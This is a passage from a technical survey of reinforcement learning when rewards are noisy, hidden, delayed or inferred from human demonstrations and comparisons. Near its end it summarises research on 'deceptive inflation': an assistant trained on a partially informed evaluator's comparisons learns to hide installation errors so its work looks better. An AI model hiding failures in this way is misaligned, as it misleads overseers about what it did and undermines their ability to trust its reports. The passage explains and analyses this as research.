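for $k$ actions, where $v$ limits the size of those numbers. It plays much the same role as $1/(1-2e)$ does for a noisy sensor. The noisy bandits of Gajane and colleagues don't fit this framework directly, however, because they need extra restrictions on the environment. An opponent who could choose outcomes freely could also choose which readings to flip, and wouldn't have to respect the known rate.

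### The price of a costly audit

The rate $T^{2/3}$ comes from a trade-off between paying for information and acting without it, as it does for an agent that averages noisy readings before it acts. Suppose the agent learns only from audits, each of which costs 1. After $m$ audits its estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it may lose that much on each of the remaining steps. The total loss is about

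$$m+\frac{T}{\sqrt{m}},$$

which is smallest at $m=(T/2)^{2/3}$, where it equals $3(T/2)^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, the agent should audit about 6,300 times and will lose about 19,000 in total.

With free feedback, the agent keeps learning while it acts. Its error at step $t$ is about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so its total loss is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\approx2\sqrt{T},$$

or 2,000 over a million steps.

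A better audit schedule doesn't improve the worst-case rate. Suppose two actions differ by $\Delta$. The agent needs about $1/\Delta^2$ audits to learn which is better, and if it makes far fewer, it may lose about $\Delta T$. When $\Delta=T^{-1/3}$, the loss from auditing and the potential loss from choosing the wrong action are both of order $T^{2/3}$, so the agent can't avoid a loss of that size. Over a million steps, this worst-case gap is 0.01. A gap of 0.4 would need only about six audits, or several times as many for high confidence.

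The same comparison explains why locally observable games are easier. The agent can learn about two candidate actions by playing them, so a wrong choice adds only $\Delta$ to the regret instead of 1. The $1/\Delta^2$ trials then add about $1/\Delta$ in total. Setting this equal to $\Delta T$ gives $\Delta=T^{-1/2}$ and regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) explains the two rates in this way, and *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) likewise distinguishes easy games from hard ones by how much regret the agent incurs to get information. The same rates hold when losses are linear in known features, as *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) proves for random outcomes and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) proves for adversarial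 ones.

The smallest total loss grows as the cube root of the cost per audit, so halving the loss requires cutting the cost per audit to one eighth.

An agent that only takes actions that might still be best will never request an audit if it knows that, apart from the information it provides, the audit is worse than another action. At $c=0.6$, a spam filter that chooses this way would never request an audit, so it would never learn. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) find the same failure in monitored MDPs, where the agent's actions can determine whether it sees its reward.

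## Rewards that are hidden at times or reported only in total

Even if every reward reading the robot receives is accurate, many may never arrive, for example because its owner is out or the sensors cover only half the house. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this with a second process, the *monitor*, which determines whether the agent sees the reward it has earned.

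### The monitored MDP

A monitored MDP joins two processes. The environment has states, actions and rewards, as in any MDP. The monitor has its own state $s^m$, actions $a^m$ and rewards $r^m$. The agent sees both states and chooses an action for each process. The environment then generates a reward $r^e$, but the agent receives

$$\hat{r}^e = \mathcal{M}(r^e, s^m, a^m),$$

which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning that it sees no reward. Its task is still to maximise the discounted total of $r^e + r^m$, including the rewards it never sees.

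In the robot's house, the monitor's state might record whether the owner is at home, and a monitor action might be to ask the owner for a rating. The monitor's reward is often negative, such as −0.2 for each question. The monitor's next state can depend on what happens in the environment, so the robot may be able to make its rewards visible by moving to a room with a camera.

The monitor changes only what the agent sees. A robot that spills water while its owner is out has done just as badly as if the owner were watching, so it shouldn't treat a missing reward as a reward of zero. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested an agent that makes this mistake. A simulated robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and could turn on monitoring at any step to see its reward, for a penalty of 0.2. The agent that counted hidden rewards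 as 0 learned to use monitoring all the time, because it valued watering a dry plant at 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without. The true value without monitoring is 1. Another agent learned to predict rewards from those it had seen and used the predictions wherever a reward was missing. It soon stopped using monitoring and came close to the best possible return.

### When the agent can learn the best policy

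A monitor is *truthful* if it shows either the exact reward or nothing. The original definition of a monitor also allows inaccurate ones, but the guarantees below require truthful ones. Otherwise the monitor could report 0 at every step, and the agent would again face unrestricted corruption.

Even a truthful monitor can mislead the agent if the chance of seeing a reward depends on the reward's size. Suppose a room gives a reward of 1 on half of all visits and 0 on the rest, and the monitor shows every 0 but only half of the 1s. In 100 visits the agent sees about 50 zeros and 25 ones, so the visible rewards average about 1/3 instead of 1/2. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) excludes this case in its formal definition by requiring the visible rewards to have the same average as all the rewards. This condition always holds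 when each action in each state has a fixed reward.

According to Mohammedalamen and Bowling, a monitored MDP is *solvable* if some policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent can't distinguish from the true one. This holds if every environment reward is visible with positive probability in at least one monitor state, and the agent can return to that combination as often as it needs. The identification theorem for cross-checked feedback gives the same condition when there are no corrupt states ($q = 0$), because "more than $2q$ observers" then means at least one.

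Kazemipour and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which only the true reward function may fit the observations. In the earlier house, the storeroom isn't worth the trip whatever its reward. If that reward is never visible, the robot can still learn an optimal policy but can't learn $R$, so the problem meets only the looser definition. In a *hopeless* problem, every policy is optimal for some reward function that fits the observations. This happens, for example, when the robot never sees any reward.

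### Why optimism fails

An optimistic agent such as UCRL2 corrects an estimate that is too high by observing rewards lower than it expected, so the estimate stays high if the rewards are hidden. Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor that has a small coin at the left end, close to where the robot starts, and a large coin at the far right. The robot can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button to turn on monitoring, which then reduces its reward.

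Suppose the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, the robot needs one step to reach the left coin and five to reach the right one, and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot initially assumes that each coin is worth 1.

| Plan | Value the robot expects | True value | Coin's reward visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left coin, no button | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| Right coin, no button | 0.96 | 0.96 | No |
| Button, then right coin | Less than 0.96 | Less than 0.96 | Yes |

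The robot takes the left coin but doesn't see the reward, so it has no reason to change its estimate. It does the same in every later episode, losing about 0.86 each time, and its regret therefore grows linearly. Pressing the button would correct the estimate, but it lowers the value of any plan by the monitoring penalty, so an optimistic robot never presses it.

Visible rewards elsewhere don't solve the problem. Parisi and colleagues consider a version in which every empty tile has a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The robot still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner. *Posterior sampling*, in which the agent draws a plausible environment at random and follows the best policy for it, can fail for the same reason. If pressing the button isn't optimal in any plausible environment, the agent never presses it.

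### Exploration that doesn't depend on rewards

Their solution is to let the agent explore according to where it has been rather than what it expects to earn. At each step $t$, the agent finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, where both the state and the action include the monitor's part. If it has tried this combination $N$ times and

$$\frac{\log t}{N} > \bar{\beta}$$

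for a fixed threshold $\bar{\beta}$, it sets out to try the combination again. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. In the corridor, pressing the button is one of the combinations, so the robot eventually presses it, however unattractive it looks.

The agent keeps a separate table for each destination to find its way there. It learns each table by Q-learning, with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise. The agent can always see this reward because it knows which state it is in. The drawback is memory use, since 200 combinations require 200 tables of 200 entries each.

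The amount of exploration is easy to bound. By step $t$, the agent has set out for any one combination at most $\log t/\bar{\beta} + 1$ times. If a trip takes at most $\bar{D}$ steps on average, then the expected number of exploratory steps is at most

$$|S||A|\bar{D}\left(\frac{\log t}{\bar{\beta}}+1\right).$$

With 200 combinations, trips of 10 steps and a threshold of 1, exploration takes up about 30,000 of the first million steps and only 43,000 of the first billion. The share of time the agent spends exploring tends to zero, but it still tries every combination infinitely often. Parisi and colleagues conclude that its behaviour converges to the optimal policy if the monitor is truthful, every reward is visible somewhere and the agent can always get from any state to any other.

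This result guarantees convergence, like the one for the Q-learning variant in the original paper on monitored MDPs. It doesn't bound regret, because it doesn't limit how long the agent's estimates can stay wrong while the agent is not exploring.

The experiments compared this method with five other ways of exploring, including optimism, on small grids with several monitors. One monitor hid each nonzero reward half the time, and others gave a penalty of 0.2 for each step with visible rewards. Over 100 runs of each combination, only the new method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs with every grid and monitor. Optimism worked best when the grid was deterministic and all rewards were visible, but even random hiding made it settle on a poor policy.

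### Rewards that never appear

If some rewards are never visible, the agent cannot learn them by exploring and needs another way to choose its actions. Kazemipour and colleagues use a *minimax-optimal* policy, which is the best policy for an environment in which every permanently hidden reward has the lowest possible value.

In their example, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which is either a snake or a treasure chest. In their experiments, the gold is worth 0.1, the chest 1 and a snake −10. The minimax-optimal agent takes the gold. If the chest is on the left, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could have in every episode, so its regret grows linearly.

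A policy that minimises worst-case regret would instead go left occasionally. If the agent goes left with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the gold, it loses $0.9(1-p)$ on average when the chest is there and $10.1p$ when the snake is. The worst-case loss is smallest when these are equal, at $p \approx 0.08$, where it is about 0.83. That is a small improvement on 0.9, and the agent would risk meeting the snake in about one episode out of 12. A designer might well prefer this policy, but it depends on the assumed minimum for the hidden reward. If the designer knew that nothing hidden could be worth less than 0.2, the policy would be to go left every time.

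### Two kinds of episode

A pessimistic agent may avoid a reward it could have seen with more effort, which is the opposite of an optimistic agent's problem. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. Both use *model-based interval estimation*, which builds a model of the environment from experience and adds a bonus for whatever the agent has rarely tried.

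In an *optimise* episode, the agent plans to earn reward. For a state and action whose reward it has seen $N$ times, it uses the average plus a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If it has never seen the reward, it assumes the minimum. It also adds bonuses for uncertainty about the monitor's rewards and about where its actions lead.

In an *observe* episode, the agent plans to see rewards that it hasn't seen before, whatever they turn out to be worth. It needs to know how likely it is to see the reward if it tries a given combination again. After $n$ failed attempts, the algorithm estimates this chance by an upper limit,

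$$1-e^{-\beta/n},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more confidence. For 99 percent confidence, $\beta$ is about 4.6, and the limit is 37 percent after 10 failures, 4.5 percent after 100 and 0.46 percent after 1,000. The agent can never prove that a reward is permanently hidden, but it gradually loses interest in looking for it.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove a bound on *sample complexity*, which here means the number of steps on which the agent's policy is worse than the minimax-optimal one by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. Let $\rho$ be the smallest chance, other than zero, of seeing a reward, and let $H$ be the longest possible episode. With high probability and ignoring logarithms, the number of such steps is at most of order

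$$\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5}\,\max\left\{|S|,\frac{1}{\rho}\right\}.$$

Kazemipour and colleagues state their theorem only for the case where $1/\rho$ is the larger term, but their proof covers both cases. For 50 states, 5 actions, episodes of 50 steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is about $6\times10^{15}$ steps when $\rho$ is above 0.02. They acknowledge that the bound isn't a guide to practical settings, and they tuned the algorithm by hand for each environment in their experiments.

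The dependence on $1/\rho$ is unavoidable, at least in bandits. If the agent sees one reward in 20, it needs 20 times as many pulls to collect the same evidence.

A bound of this kind doesn't directly limit regret, because the agent may still fall short by up to $\varepsilon$ on every step that isn't counted as bad. If the designer knows $T$ and sets $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, the bound on the number of bad steps and the total of the small shortfalls, $\varepsilon T$, both grow as $T^{3/4}$. The agent's total loss in discounted value relative to the minimax-optimal policy is then sublinear. If the problem isn't solvable, regret relative to the true best policy can still be linear, as it is for the agent that never finds the treasure chest.

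On the 48 benchmarks from the earlier paper, Monitored MBIE-EB did better than directed exploration on 43 and about as well on the other five. None of these benchmarks has permanently hidden rewards, so Kazemipour and colleagues added a grid called Bottleneck that has them. There, directed exploration with random initial estimates kept visiting the hidden cells, because it never observed a reward that could correct its estimates for them. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when monitoring showed only 5 percent of the other rewards. It needed about 30 percent fewer steps when it knew in advance how the monitor worked. But every hidden cell in Bottleneck was worth −10, the minimum, so the experiment favored pessimism and didn't measure how much it can hurt performance.

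### Predicting unseen rewards from similar ones

A pessimistic agent also ignores what it could infer from similar situations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe a robot that waters plants in a room where only the left half is monitored. A minimax-optimal agent that treats every state separately would have to assume the worst possible reward for anything it does in the right half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead trained a neural network to predict rewards from the agent's view of the room, using only data from the left half. The robot then watered plants about equally well in both halves, although the problem is formally unsolvable.

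The network succeeded because plants that look alike have the same reward. Like the assumption that rewards change smoothly between neighbouring states, this is an extra restriction on the reward function, and it can be wrong in the same way. When there were cacti in the right half only, where watering one gives a reward of −1, the robot watered them about as often as the plants. The network's average squared error was at least two billion times as large for hidden rewards as for visible ones. Much of that ratio comes from an almost perfect fit to the visible rewards, since predicting 1 instead of −1 gives a squared error of only 4.

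To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 networks from different random starting points. The networks' predictions may match for familiar plants but differ for unfamiliar ones. The robot repeatedly drew 10 networks and improved its policy for either the five or the one that predicted the lowest return. With the ordinary network, the robot watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious policies reduced that by about 80 percent and watered ordinary plants 16 to 30 percent more often. No theorem supports these results, and the method depends on the networks' predictions differing wherever they are likely to be wrong.

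### Paying to see a reward

In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent can see any reward by accepting a fixed penalty. This setting corresponds to a monitored MDP with a single monitor state and two monitor actions, to ask or not to ask, where asking always reveals the reward. Parisi and colleagues credit Schulze and Evans (2018) and Krueger and colleagues (2020) with showing that optimism has shortcomings here too.

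Observing a reward is worthwhile only if the agent has enough steps left to use what it learns. Suppose a robot knows that the kitchen gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and that the hall gives either 1 on every step, with probability 0.01, or 0 on every step. Asking to see the hall's reward subtracts 0.2. Going to the hall for one step and asking therefore lowers the robot's expected reward by 0.69 compared with staying in the kitchen. If the hall's reward turns out to be 1, the robot gains an extra 0.5 on each remaining step, so the expected gain is 0.005 per remaining step. The trip is worthwhile only if more than 138 steps remain. If asking revealed the reward only 5 percent of the time, the robot would need more than 2,760 steps.

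An optimistic robot would go to the hall and stay there without ever asking. If the hall is worth 0, the robot loses 0.5 on every step.

An agent that must pay to see rewards can recover the same ones as when seeing them is free. If rewards are fixed, one purchase per room is enough, as with verified readings. Random rewards require repeated purchases, and worst-case regret can then grow as $T^{2/3}$, as it does with costly audits.

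### One total per episode

An agent may also learn how well it did overall without learning which steps earned the reward. Suppose an episode lasts $H$ steps and the robot visits state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times. Its only feedback is the sum

$$\sum_s n(s)R(s).$$

Each episode gives one equation, and different visit counts give different equations. Three suitable episodes of four steps each are enough to recover the rewards of three rooms:

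| Steps in kitchen | Steps in hall | Steps in shower | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |

Subtracting the second row from the first shows that the kitchen is worth 0.7 more than the hall. The rewards must then be 0.8 for the kitchen and 0.1 for the hall, and the last row gives 0 for the shower. If the totals are noisy, the agent can collect more episodes and estimate the rewards by least squares.

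This works only if the agent can vary its visits enough. Two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ produce the same total in every episode exactly when

$$\sum_s n(s)\big(R(s)-R'(s)\big)=0$$

for every set of visit counts that can occur. Suppose the robot must choose one of two routes, either through the hall and kitchen or through the porch and garden, and spends one step in each room. It learns that the routes are worth 0.9 and 0.6. But it always visits the hall and the kitchen equally often, so it can't tell whether they are worth 0.1 and 0.8 or the other way round.

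In this house, the agent can find the best policy without knowing $R$. A policy's expected return is an average of its episodes' totals, and both reward functions give the same totals. A permanently hidden reward is different because it may affect how good a policy is.

The ambiguity matters if the environment changes. If the robot moves to a house where it can stay in either the hall or the kitchen, guessing wrong about which room is better loses it 0.7 reward per step. Least squares with a preference for small values would assign 0.45 to each room, so the robot would have no reason to prefer one. Potential shaping without discounting can create the same ambiguity, because the extra terms cancel when all episodes start in one fixed state and end in another.

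Random transitions can make more rewards identifiable. If a moving walkway takes the robot from the hall to the kitchen or the bedroom with equal probability, every policy visits the two rooms equally often in expectation. The robot still sees which room it reached in each episode, so comparing the totals of individual episodes reveals the difference between the two rooms' rewards.

The regret rate of Efroni and colleagues, the square root of the number of episodes $K$, is easiest to derive when the agent knows the transition probabilities. Each policy then has a known list of expected visits to every state and action, and its expected return is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the unknown rewards as weights. That makes the problem a linear bandit with $d = |S||A|$ dimensions, for which the best guarantees without corruption are of order $d\sqrt{K}$. Since an episode's total can be as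 large as $H$ instead of 1, the regret is at most of order

$$|S||A|H\sqrt{K},$$

ignoring logarithms. With 25 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, this is a million after a million episodes, or 1 out of a possible 10 per episode. After 100 million episodes it is 0.1 per episode.

These guarantees require the totals to reflect the true reward $R$. If a total includes the broken shower sensor's readings, the agent will recover the observed reward $\hat{R}$ instead, and the data from every episode will appear consistent with it.

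### Late feedback

If each reward arrives $d$ steps late, the effect on regret depends on how the rewards are generated. When they follow fixed probabilities, the agent lacks at most the last $d$ rewards, so it pulls each inferior arm at most about $d$ extra times. When an adversary picks the rewards, the agent can run $d+1$ copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives its feedback before its next turn. Each copy acts for $T/(d+1)$ steps and has regret of order $\sqrt{T/(d+1)}$, so the total is of order $\sqrt{(d+1)T}$. With a delay of 99 steps, the regret is therefore 10 times as large as without delay. Joulani and colleagues likewise found that delay adds to regret when rewards follow fixed probabilities and multiplies it when an adversary picks them.

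Both arguments assume that the feedback eventually arrives. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a robot that spills water while its owner is out. If the floor is still wet when the owner comes home, the owner can give the robot a bad rating, but if the floor has dried, the rating never comes. They argue that the reward is then hidden rather than delayed.

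## Feedback from people: demonstrations and comparisons

An owner may never give the robot a rating. People usually show what they value by what they do or by saying which of two things they prefer. Everitt and colleagues treat such evidence as decoupled feedback, because someone who sets off from the hall for the kitchen shows the robot something about the kitchen while both are still in the hall. As with the total for an episode, many reward functions may fit the evidence.

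### One way of behaving, many rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that explains a person's behaviour. Suppose the robot's owner, who knows the true reward, always goes to the kitchen and stays there. This behaviour fits a reward of 0.8 for the kitchen and 0 for every other room, but it also fits 0.8 for the kitchen and 0.79 for the others. It even fits an equal reward for all rooms, because the owner would then have no reason to leave the kitchen.

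*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes an early response to this problem. Ng and Russell (2000) choose the reward function that best separates the observed policy from all others. This rule picks one candidate, but nothing in the observed behaviour favours it over the rest.

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which rewards fit when the observer knows every optimal action in every state. Take any function $\Psi$ of the state, and any penalty $g(s,a)$ that is zero for the optimal actions and positive for the others. Then the reward

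$$R'(s,a) = \Psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')\mid s,a] - g(s,a)$$

has the same optimal actions as $R$. Under $R'$, the best total that the person can get from state $s$ is $\Psi(s)$, and each suboptimal action loses $g(s,a)$. The behaviour reveals neither $\Psi$ nor the size of the penalties.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes gives more away. In a common model, the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

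$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of the action, $V(s)$ is the value of the state and $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, taking logarithms gives

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a] + \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

This equation has the same form as the previous one, except that the frequency of each choice now fixes the last term. The function $V$ is still free, and Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of $V$ gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour. A house with 25 rooms and 4 actions has 100 unknown rewards, but the behaviour provides only 75 independent probabilities, so 25 numbers remain undetermined, one for each room.

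### A second discount factor or environment

The free numbers remain because a choice mixes its immediate reward with the value of where it leads. Suppose a person can choose the kitchen or the hall at every step, with $\lambda = 1$. Choosing the kitchen may earn an immediate $u$, and each step spent there may earn $x$. The odds of choosing the kitchen then have the logarithm

$$u + \gamma x.$$

With a discount factor of 0.5, the behaviour is the same whether the person enjoys going to the kitchen or being in it.

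| Explanation | Chance of choosing the kitchen, γ = 0.5 | Chance, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the kitchen earns 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Being in the kitchen earns 2 | 73% | 86% |

We could tell which explanation is right by observing a more patient person with the same rewards, or by changing the house. For example, if the door to the hall jams half the time, so that the person may end up in the kitchen anyway, the logarithm becomes $u+\tfrac12\gamma x$.

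Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Any reward that fits the first person's behaviour differs from $R$ by some $w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')\mid s,a]$. Any reward that fits the second person's behaviour differs from it by an expression of the same kind, with its own function $\tilde{w}$, discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ and transition probabilities. A reward that fits both people must satisfy both descriptions at once, so

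$$w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')\mid s,a] = \tilde{w}(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde{w}(s')\mid s,a] \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

They call a pair of settings *value-distinguishing* if this equation holds only when $w$ or $\tilde{w}$ is constant. Observing behaviour in both settings then determines $R$ up to a constant.

The condition can fail. Suppose a lift stops at each floor on a fixed timetable, and its passenger chooses only what to listen to. The choice never depends on how pleasant each floor is, so a second discount factor gives no information about it. The condition can also hold but leave the estimate too imprecise to be useful. In the kitchen example, if the robot's estimate of each logarithm is off by up to 0.1, its estimate of $x$ can be off by 0.5 when the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and by 20 when they are 0.5 and 0.51.

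A known deadline can replace the second person. If nothing after the last choice matters, that choice depends only on $u$, and the choice before it depends on $u+\gamma x$. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour before a deadline determines the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step, the robot knows the final reward, and the person's possible routes are varied enough.

These results assume that rewards don't depend on the next state, so they don't contradict what Skalse and colleagues proved about reusing a learned reward in another environment.

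### When the person's mistakes are unknown

This also assumes that the robot knows how the person turns rewards into choices, including the value of $\lambda$. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the resulting policy, and a policy of always going to the kitchen has at least three explanations.

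| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action | The kitchen is good |
| Picks the worst action | The kitchen is bad |
| Ignores rewards | All rooms are equal |

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The No Free Lunch theorem therefore implies that, without assumptions about the planner, the robot can't guarantee less than half the largest possible regret. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, since someone who always picks the worst action for the reversed rewards behaves the same in every environment as someone who always picks the best action for the original rewards.

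Preferring the simplest explanation does little to identify the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Given the shortest program for any pair that fits the behavior, a few extra instructions make it run the planner on the reward and print the policy. A few more turn that policy into a planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so simplicity also barely separates a reward function from its opposite.

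Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than the empty one. They argue that it would have to include details such as how far irrelevant numbers shift the prices people will pay, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the policy alone doesn't determine which details to include. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture, though it does require a programming language in which operations such as the reversal are short.

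They answer that the robot needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about reasonable rewards or planners that cannot be learned from observation. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. Even a weak assumption can help. If the robot knows that its owner picks the better of two rooms more often than the worse one, it can rule out the reversed explanation, just as it can use a noisy sensor once it knows that the sensor is right more often than wrong.

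Too strong an assumption about people's mistakes also causes errors. A robot that treats every mistake as random will conclude that an owner who forgets an umbrella on nine rainy days out of ten likes getting wet. Armstrong and Mindermann point to one compromise, a method that starts with a planner that errs at random and then adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who errs systematically.

### An assistant that misreads its human

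Even a rational person's behaviour can mislead a robot that misperceives it. Everitt and colleagues construct an example in *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, where a person and a robot act together to maximise the same reward, but the robot has to infer the reward from the person's actions.

Suppose a person and an assistant are always in the same room, either a kitchen or a study. The assistant can take them both to either room, or wait and let the person act. Whenever it waits in the study, it sees the person try to stay there. Two hypotheses explain this.

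| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Room the person prefers | Kitchen | Study |
| What the person does in the study | Tries to leave | Tries to stay |
| What the assistant sees | Tries to stay | Tries to stay |
| Chance that they end up in the kitchen | 50% | 50% |
| Does the assistant misperceive actions in the study? | Yes | No |

Under hypothesis 1, an attempt to leave succeeds half the time, and under hypothesis 2, an attempt to stay fails half the time. The assistant sees the same actions and the same movements either way, so waiting longer provides no new evidence. In the kitchen, the person's actions don't affect where the two of them go next, so the assistant can't infer a preference from what the person does there.

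If the assistant assigns a higher probability to accurate perception than to misperception, it infers that the person prefers the study and takes them there at every step from then on. If hypothesis 1 is true and the rooms are worth 1 and 0, the assistant loses 1 at each of those steps. Its objective is to maximize the true reward, and it uses the person's actions only as evidence about that reward, but like the CR agent, it cannot test this evidence.

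In the observation graph, the study is the only observer of each room. With one corrupt state, the identification theorem would require three observers or one safe observer. Everitt and colleagues expect demonstrations not to meet this requirement in many settings. They add that the construction is more elaborate than the one that fools an ordinary reinforcement learner, so such assistants may be less vulnerable in practice.

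### Comparisons

Instead of watching people act, a designer can show them two runs of the robot and ask which is better. Language model developers use this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train their systems. The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring one run depends on the difference between the two runs' total rewards:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G(\xi_1)-G(\xi_2))}}.$$

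Here $G(\xi)$ is the return of run $\xi$, its total reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the better run. Solving for the difference gives

$$G(\xi_1)-G(\xi_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)}{1-P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)}.$$

With enough answers, the robot can determine every probability and therefore every difference in return between runs. If it sets one run's return to zero, it can calculate all the others. But adding 10 to every return leaves the differences unchanged, so the comparisons determine $G$ only up to an added constant. This constant doesn't affect the choice of policy because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. It resembles the unknown offset in decoupled approval, except that the same constant applies to all the runs.

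The individual rewards are less certain than the returns. Skalse and colleagues set out what each kind of feedback leaves open, even with unlimited data. (None reveals the reward of a step that can't happen, so the table leaves those out.)

| Feedback | Changes to R that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any $\Psi$, and any positive penalties for other actions |
| Choices of a randomly erring person | Potential shaping, and shifts between next states that keep an action's average reward |
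| Exact totals of whole runs | Shaping with $\Phi = 0$ in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ in every starting state |
| Comparisons of gambles between whole runs | The same shaping, and multiplying R by a positive number |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | None |

Fragments leave nothing open because someone can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero.

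Random errors help here too. A person who never erred would reveal only the order of the runs. Suppose the owner ranks the kitchen above the hall and the hall above the cellar. The robot can take its owner to the hall, or use an unreliable lift that stops at the kitchen or the cellar with equal probability. If the kitchen is worth 1 and the cellar 0, the lift is worth 0.5 on average. The hall is then the better choice if it is worth 0.9 but the worse one if it is worth 0.1, although the ranking is the same in both cases. Comparisons between gambles would show which choice is better, and so would the error rates.

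The error rates are informative only if the model is right. If $\beta$ is unknown, so is the scale of the returns. If the owner gives the right answer 90 percent of the time however close the options are, the model with $\beta=1$ implies that the kitchen is 2.2 above the hall, the hall is 2.2 above the cellar, and the kitchen is also 2.2 above the cellar. The first two differences imply that the third should be 4.4, so the robot can at least detect that the model is wrong.

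### Evaluators who see only part of a run

People often judge a run from a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* assumes that such an evaluator sees an observation $o$, forms beliefs $B(\xi\mid o)$ about which run produced it, and compares the *expected* returns

$$(BG)(o) = \sum_{\xi}B(\xi\mid o)\,G(\xi).$$

A learner that ignores this treats the expected return as the real one. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and may then try to install a program called CUDA. Success adds 10 to the return and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation in a way that hides error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts a further 1. When a log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator considers it equally likely that the assistant stopped there or that it hid a failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the plans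 compare as follows.

| Plan after installing the drivers | True expected return | Return as it appears to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this evaluator's comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*. The assistant would stop only if the evaluator suspected a hidden failure with probability above 5/6. The paper also describes *overjustification*, in which an assistant gives up true reward to prove that it did well. If observations are deterministic and the assistant learns a policy that isn't optimal for the true reward, then, apart from ties, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

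Could a designer who knows the evaluator's beliefs correct for them? The comparisons determine $BG$ up to a constant, so two return functions are indistinguishable if they differ by some $G'$ with $BG'=0$. Returns also have to be sums of state rewards. If $\Gamma$ is the matrix that turns state rewards into returns, the remaining ambiguity is

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

the set of differences that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs and that some reward function could produce. The comparisons determine $G$ up to a constant exactly when this set contains only zero.

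In the CUDA example, it contains more. A successful installation gives the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. If the evaluator considers both cases equally likely, we can compare the true returns with an alternative.

| Outcome | True return | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, errors would have been logged | 11 | 7 |
| CUDA installed, errors would have been hidden | 11 | 15 |
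| Average, as the evaluator judges it | 11 | 11 |

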